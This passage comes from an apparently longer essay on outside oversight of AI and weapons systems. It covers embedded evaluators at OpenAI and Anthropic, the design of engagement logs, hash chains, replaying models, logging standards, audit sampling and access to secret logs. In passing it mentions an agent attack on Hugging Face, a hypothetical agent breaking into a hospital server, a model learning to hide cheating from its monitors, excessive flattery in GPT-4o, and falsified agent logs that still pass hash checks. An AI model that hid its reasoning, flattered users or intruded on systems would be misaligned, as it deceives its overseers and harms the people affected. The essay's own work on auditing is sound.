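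Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but the November terms fall short of that, as Transluce itself says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must inform the company before any substantive conversation, so an engineer who knew about an embarrassing incident would have good reason to keep quiet. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

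OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. The six-week assessment is a pilot, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller one in early 2027.

Redactions can limit what an evaluator publishes even when its access is good. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October. METR was free to give its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help competitors.

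Cotra (2026) had warned about this problem in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. No settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so an evaluator's conclusion depends heavily on judgment, which other researchers cannot test without the evidence. Anthropic's worry about competitors is plausible for data on research speed. It would be much less plausible for an incident, since a rival should learn very little about how to train a model from a description of what an agent did on somebody else's server.

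### Evaluators compared with a form

A company fills in California's form only after it notices an incident and decides that it qualifies. An evaluator with access to transcripts could find incidents the company missed. While investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR read thousands of logs on a laptop the company provided. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught that attack, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development.

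An evaluator who finds an incident may not be able to tell the people affected. Suppose Transluce found a transcript showing an agent breaking into a hospital's server. If the agent ran on an internal-only model, Transluce could not publish the result. It would give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and its published terms do not mention warning the hospital. An incident report filed with a regulator would at least inform someone outside the company who has a public duty. In California, the attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that fails to file one.

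Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners work for an authority that can give the bank orders, whereas METR's staff are inside Anthropic by agreement. If they found a serious fault, they could publish it but not require Anthropic to fix it. Critics of the arrangement therefore want stronger government oversight, and they also point to conflicts of interest in the auditing industry. METR avoids the most obvious conflict by taking no money from AI companies.

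These arrangements are also least likely to give access to the records of a model used in a hospital or a targeting system. OpenAI's assessors mainly look at training, testing and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic gives METR broader access but can redact customer data (quoted in Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). That data would almost certainly include a dispatch centre's emergency calls or an army's queries about targets. Investigators of the ambulance death would still have to ask the dispatch centre, the vendor and the model's maker separately, and would depend on each having kept its part of the record.

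## What makes a log usable to an outsider

An investigator who has a complete log might still be unable to read it, trust it, put it in context or act on it. Engineers have to make the log readable and hard to falsify before anything goes wrong. Obtaining the log and acting on it depend mostly on laws and institutions.

Ordinary technical logs seldom suit outsiders. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that developers keep these logs to find faults in a system they know well, whereas an auditor may arrive much later and see only part of the system. *Brain API* (2026) tested whether an ordinary log of approved and rejected requests was enough to answer six questions an auditor might ask. The log alone was enough for two. A fuller record from the paper's own system was enough for all six, though the system's designers had also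 chosen the questions.

### What an engagement log must hold

In the hypothetical port shoot-down, software labelled a private aircraft a cruise missile and an operator agreed to fire. The end of a good log might look like this:

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:07.2 | Classifier, version 4.3 | Civil aircraft, 58% |
| 02:14:13.2 | Classifier, version 4.3 | Cruise missile, 83% |
| 02:14:13.5 | Console | Red symbol, advice to fire, 19-second countdown; no percentage |
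| 02:14:24.5 | Operator | Pressed consent |
| 02:14:25.7 | Classifier, version 4.3 | Civil aircraft, 64% |
| 02:14:26.0 | Launcher | Interceptor fired |

The battery would also keep the radar data and the rules in force that night. One rule required the crew to radio a warning to any aircraft that the software had labelled civil within the past minute.

From this record, an investigator could establish that the crew should have sent a warning, but that the console never showed the operator the earlier label. The label also changed back 0.3 seconds before the launch, and the system fired anyway. Removing any one item would block a conclusion:

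| Missing item | What nobody could then establish |
|---|---|
| Synchronised time | Whether the label changed back before or after the launch |
| Radar data | Whether the classifier misread good data or the radar supplied bad data |
| Software and model version | Which other batteries have the same fault |
| Outputs with confidence | That the classifier had wavered |
| What the screen showed | Whether the operator could have known about the earlier label |
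| What the operator did | Whether she consented or the battery was in automatic mode |
| Rules in force | Whether the crew had to send a warning |

UN Regulation 157 allows one-second resolution in cars, which would be too coarse to show which of the last two entries came first. The screen is the easiest item to overlook. The Aegis tapes lacked the senior officers' displays, and the log clauses in Kelly's and Schiff's bills do not mention the display. Engineers could record the screen without filming it by storing the values sent to the console and the version of the display software, then redrawing it later.

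Even a perfect copy of the screen would not show where the operator was looking. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes an assistant for guarding a military camp that makes its user click on each report and logs the clicks. The clicks are useful evidence of timing, but Zhao (2026) notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a record of approval does not show what the approver understood.

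Existing formats tend to cover only part of what investigators need. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) surveyed more than 25 formats for logging automated decisions. None combined the context and logic of a decision with human overrides, timing, data quality and links to other systems.

Not everything stored needs to go to a regulator. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) separates what belongs in an incident report from what developers and users should keep for investigators who ask. The battery's report could be a page long, provided the unit kept the radar data, the model and the display software.

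### What a hash chain proves

To trust the log, an outsider must be able to tell whether anyone has changed it. Engineers usually check this with a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character gives a different fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find another text with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the formula for a system that controls software agents:

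hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, the two bars join them, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone changed "civil aircraft" to "cruise missile" in the battery's first entry, the first fingerprint and the five after it would no longer match.

Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, or delete the last two entries and still have a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) therefore recommends that a second party hold the latest fingerprint and the number of entries. A SHA-256 fingerprint is usually written as 64 characters and reveals practically nothing about the engagement, so an army could give one to a court every hour.

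More fundamentally, a chain cannot prove that the system recorded every event. The battery at the port might track three aircraft one night and log all three. On another night, it might log three but also lock on to a fourth that the recorder skips. Both nights would produce the same log and the same valid chain, so no test of the log alone could tell them apart. Zhao uses this argument to prove that if operators could leave out a violation without changing any independent record, no sound method can confirm a claim such as "a person approved every action".

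A hash chain can verify even when the log is false or incomplete. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered a program that runs an AI coding agent so that it kept a false record. The program left out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14. All 28 records passed the hash chain check. Entries can also be lost without any dishonesty. Shaw used a database that confirmed each entry before saving it to disk. Crashes in five test runs destroyed the records of seven decisions that the system had already sent out, but every chain still verified.

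A second recorder that the first one's owner does not control lets an outsider check the log for alterations. Dai and colleagues placed one between the agent program and the model, then compared the two records. In one set of tests, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Careful reading worked much less well in another set, where panels of three people spotted 37 percent of altered records and wrongly suspected 10 percent of clean ones. These rates come from coding agents and would not carry over to a missile battery, but having a second record to compare with the log would still be an advantage there.

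At the port, the launcher could keep its own count of launches. If it counted 14 and the log listed 13, the log would be missing a launch. But this count would not reveal a mistaken lock that the operator aborted. To catch near misses like that, the second recorder would have to sit on the line between the classifier and the console. It could number every message, as *HANSARD* (2026) proposes for systems of several AI agents, so that a deleted message would leave a gap. This method can detect deletions only on lines that have a recorder.

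Shaw tested a stricter design, which gives no answer until it has saved the decision. Across 70 runs with deliberate faults, such as crashes and full disks, and 155,946 requests, every decision that reached a client was in the record. At low load, saving each entry took about 45 percent of the server's time per decision. The delay might be tolerable in a battery, but a refusal to fire because of a full disk could get the crew killed. Another setting lets an action go ahead without a decision and records the gap. This is probably the better choice for a weapon, since an outsider would at least know that something was missing.

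### Replaying a learned model

If the battery had kept its radar data and the exact version of its model, an investigator could run the classifier again. The replay should produce the same labels and percentages, apart from small differences in the percentages if it runs on a chip that rounds numbers differently. A large mismatch would suggest that someone had altered the log or kept the wrong model. The stored data must begin well before the first label, because the tracking software's output depends on earlier data.

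Investigators could also change one input at a time. If lowering the speed by 10 percent returned the label to "civil aircraft", they would know that speed had affected the result. But the test would not explain why the model had learned to associate the original speed with missiles. That explanation would lie somewhere in the model's training data and its very large number of weights.

A recording of a neural network's internal states consists of numbers that perhaps nobody can interpret. Older proposals were more optimistic about what recordings would show. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) expected a recording of a robot's ethical reasoning to reveal "exactly why" it had made a wrong decision, which is plausible for a program that applies written rules one after another.

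Even a company with full access to its own system can fail to find the cause of an incident. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each apparently beneficial, might together have caused it. Language models often write out their reasoning, which can help investigators, but Ezell and colleagues also cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating taught it to hide the cheating.

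Regulators do not always need the deeper explanation. If a classifier labeled 30 of 200 recordings of light aircraft as missiles in a replay, that would be reason enough to take it out of service.

### The logging standards

The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed a flight recorder for robots in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), arguing that investigators would need one to discover why a robot had caused an accident. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) gives a draft specification. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot's behaviour. Each record carries the time on both the robot's clock and the recorder's, in case they disagree.

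The draft's requirements would be too weak for a weapon's log. Sensor readings, decisions and the reasons for them are all optional, so a record containing little more than the time could comply. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. The draft's checksum would detect accidental damage but not forgery, because a forger could calculate a new checksum.

IEEE 7001, a transparency standard from the engineers' association IEEE, covers autonomous systems in general, including safety-critical ones, according to the OECD's *IEEE 7001-2021*. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft's five levels for accident investigators:

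- Level 1: a recording of the robot's surroundings.
- Level 2: time-stamped sensor inputs, user commands and physical actions.
- Level 3: the same in a standard format, plus high-level decisions.
- Level 4: the reasons for those decisions.
- Level 5: tools for visualising the log.

The port log would reach level 3 if it used a standard format. Level 4 would be hard for any learned classifier to reach. A general claim of compliance with the draft would mean little, because a system needed to reach only level 1 for one of five groups of people. For example, a robot with a good user manual but no recorder could have complied.

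The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are working on a standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970. The November 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), would help outsiders mainly by requiring makers to document their logs, so that an investigator could read them without guessing. Where applicable, a maker would have to describe the structure of its log data, justify the precision of its timestamps and explain what happens when the log's memory overflows.

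But risk determines which events the system logs, so a danger that the maker failed to foresee might not be logged. The draft concedes that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. According to the German engineering association VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), outsiders may access the logs only if they have the necessary permissions and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. The standard leaves the question of who gets permission to other rules.

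According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), ISO/IEC 24970 reached its final draft in spring 2026. Zhao lists it at the final voting stage from 28 August. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, is meant to show companies how to meet the AI Act's logging duty. CEN-CENELEC lists May 2027 as the companion's publication date, six months before the first high-risk duties begin. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so an army would follow either standard only by choice or under national law.

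### How many engagements to review

An outside body cannot study every log of a busy weapon, but it can examine a random sample. Suppose 0.5 percent of engagements are faulty and reviewers draw 300. They have about a 78 percent chance (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰) of finding at least one fault. To raise that to 95 percent, they need 598 logs, the smallest n for which 0.995ⁿ is at most 0.05. At two hours per log, one person would need about 30 working weeks to review them.

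This calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every fault. If they recognised only half, for example because the logs did not record the screen, a sample of 300 would have only a 53 percent chance of revealing a fault, and a 95 percent chance would require 1,197 logs. Finding no faults in 300 logs rules out only fault rates above about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

Good logs let reviewers search for faults more efficiently. Suppose the classifier's label changed shortly before firing in 4 percent of engagements, and those engagements contained 80 percent of all faults. If one in ten of them were faulty, reviewers would need to check only 29 to have a 95 percent chance of finding a fault. They would still need a random sample of all engagements to estimate the overall fault rate, because the targeted sample would overstate it.

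The military should hand over a numbered list of engagements, including aborted ones, and the latest fingerprint before the outside body draws the numbers of the engagements it will review. If a unit knew in advance which logs reviewers would open, it could tidy up those and ignore the rest.

### Access to secret records

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for the decisions of AI agents to remain verifiable by "authorised parties". Governments and companies can give such parties access to a log in several ways without publishing it.

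| Method | What the outsider gets | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared inspectors | The full log, reading tools and interviews | Finding the cause of one shoot-down | The public must take their findings on trust |
| Secure reading room | Chosen files on the owner's computers | Checking an official account against the log | The owner chooses the files |
| Third-party custody | A sealed copy, which opens under agreed conditions | Preventing deletion during a dispute | Nobody can read it until the conditions are met |
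| Statistics-only queries | Counts and rates | Spotting a rise in errors | They cannot explain a single case |

Cleared inspectors would suit the port case best, because someone has to compare the radar data, the screen and the rules. They also need a way to report their findings. Even if they may not publish details, they could tell a parliamentary committee whether the official account was accurate and whether other batteries should stop using version 4.3. The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI have a similar role, though the companies can redact some of what the evaluators write.

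The World Central Kitchen case shows the weakness of a reading room, since Israel let Australia's representative watch the drone video only without sound.

Having a custodian hold a copy of the log would help while the parties are still arguing about access. For example, the International Court of Justice could not check whether Israel had obeyed its order to preserve evidence. If a custodian had held an encrypted copy, deleting the original would have been pointless. But if the military held the only key, it could still refuse to open the copy, so a court or another trusted body would need a key too.

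Even queries that return only statistics can reveal the figures for a single battery. If all batteries together had 37 wrong labels and all except the port battery had 31, the port battery had six. The system could block queries about small groups or add random noise to its answers, though the noise would make the figures less precise. Outsiders would also have to trust the military's definition of a "wrong label" unless inspectors sometimes opened a few of the files.

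A combination would probably work best. A custodian could hold the sealed logs, routine queries could show which units had rising errors, and cleared inspectors could open those units' logs.

### Objections to outside review

Military officials can reasonably object that logs reveal methods. The port log would show an enemy which radar signals the classifier labels as civil aircraft. One technical reply is to disclose single entries, as in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which encrypts each event and can reveal one while letting an outsider check that it belongs to the sealed record. A ministry could then release the console entry and keep the radar data secret. But it could also release only the entries that made it look good, so someone with clearance would still have to read the rest.

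A large archive of engagement logs would also be an attractive target for spies. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a way to erase the contents of old entries without breaking the hash chain, so the fact and outcome of each decision can still be proved. This leaves less for spies to steal, but it destroys the evidence needed for a replay. The contents would have to be kept for longer than a serious investigation, which can take years.

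Operators worry instead that a log might help convict them. The right against self-incrimination mainly covers statements people are compelled to make, and seldom covers recordings that already exist. American companies do not have this right. A fair compromise would follow aviation by restricting the use of operators' statements and voice recordings while giving investigators full access to the machine's data. Logs can also clear people. Without the console entry, the operator at the port would have had trouble proving that the civil label never appeared on her screen.

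Defensive record-keeping is harder to prevent. People who know that others will review their work may click through every warning to make the record look tidy, or move awkward conversations to an unrecorded line. Commanders may ask manufacturers to log less. Automatic recording limits this, because operators cannot leave out inconvenient entries, and timestamps can show that someone who acknowledged fifty detailed reports in half a second each was not reading them. But it does not capture conversations in the corridor. Logging may also make an operator hesitate and fire too late at a real missile. A military could test for this hesitation by comparing crews' reaction times in exercises with the recorder on and off.
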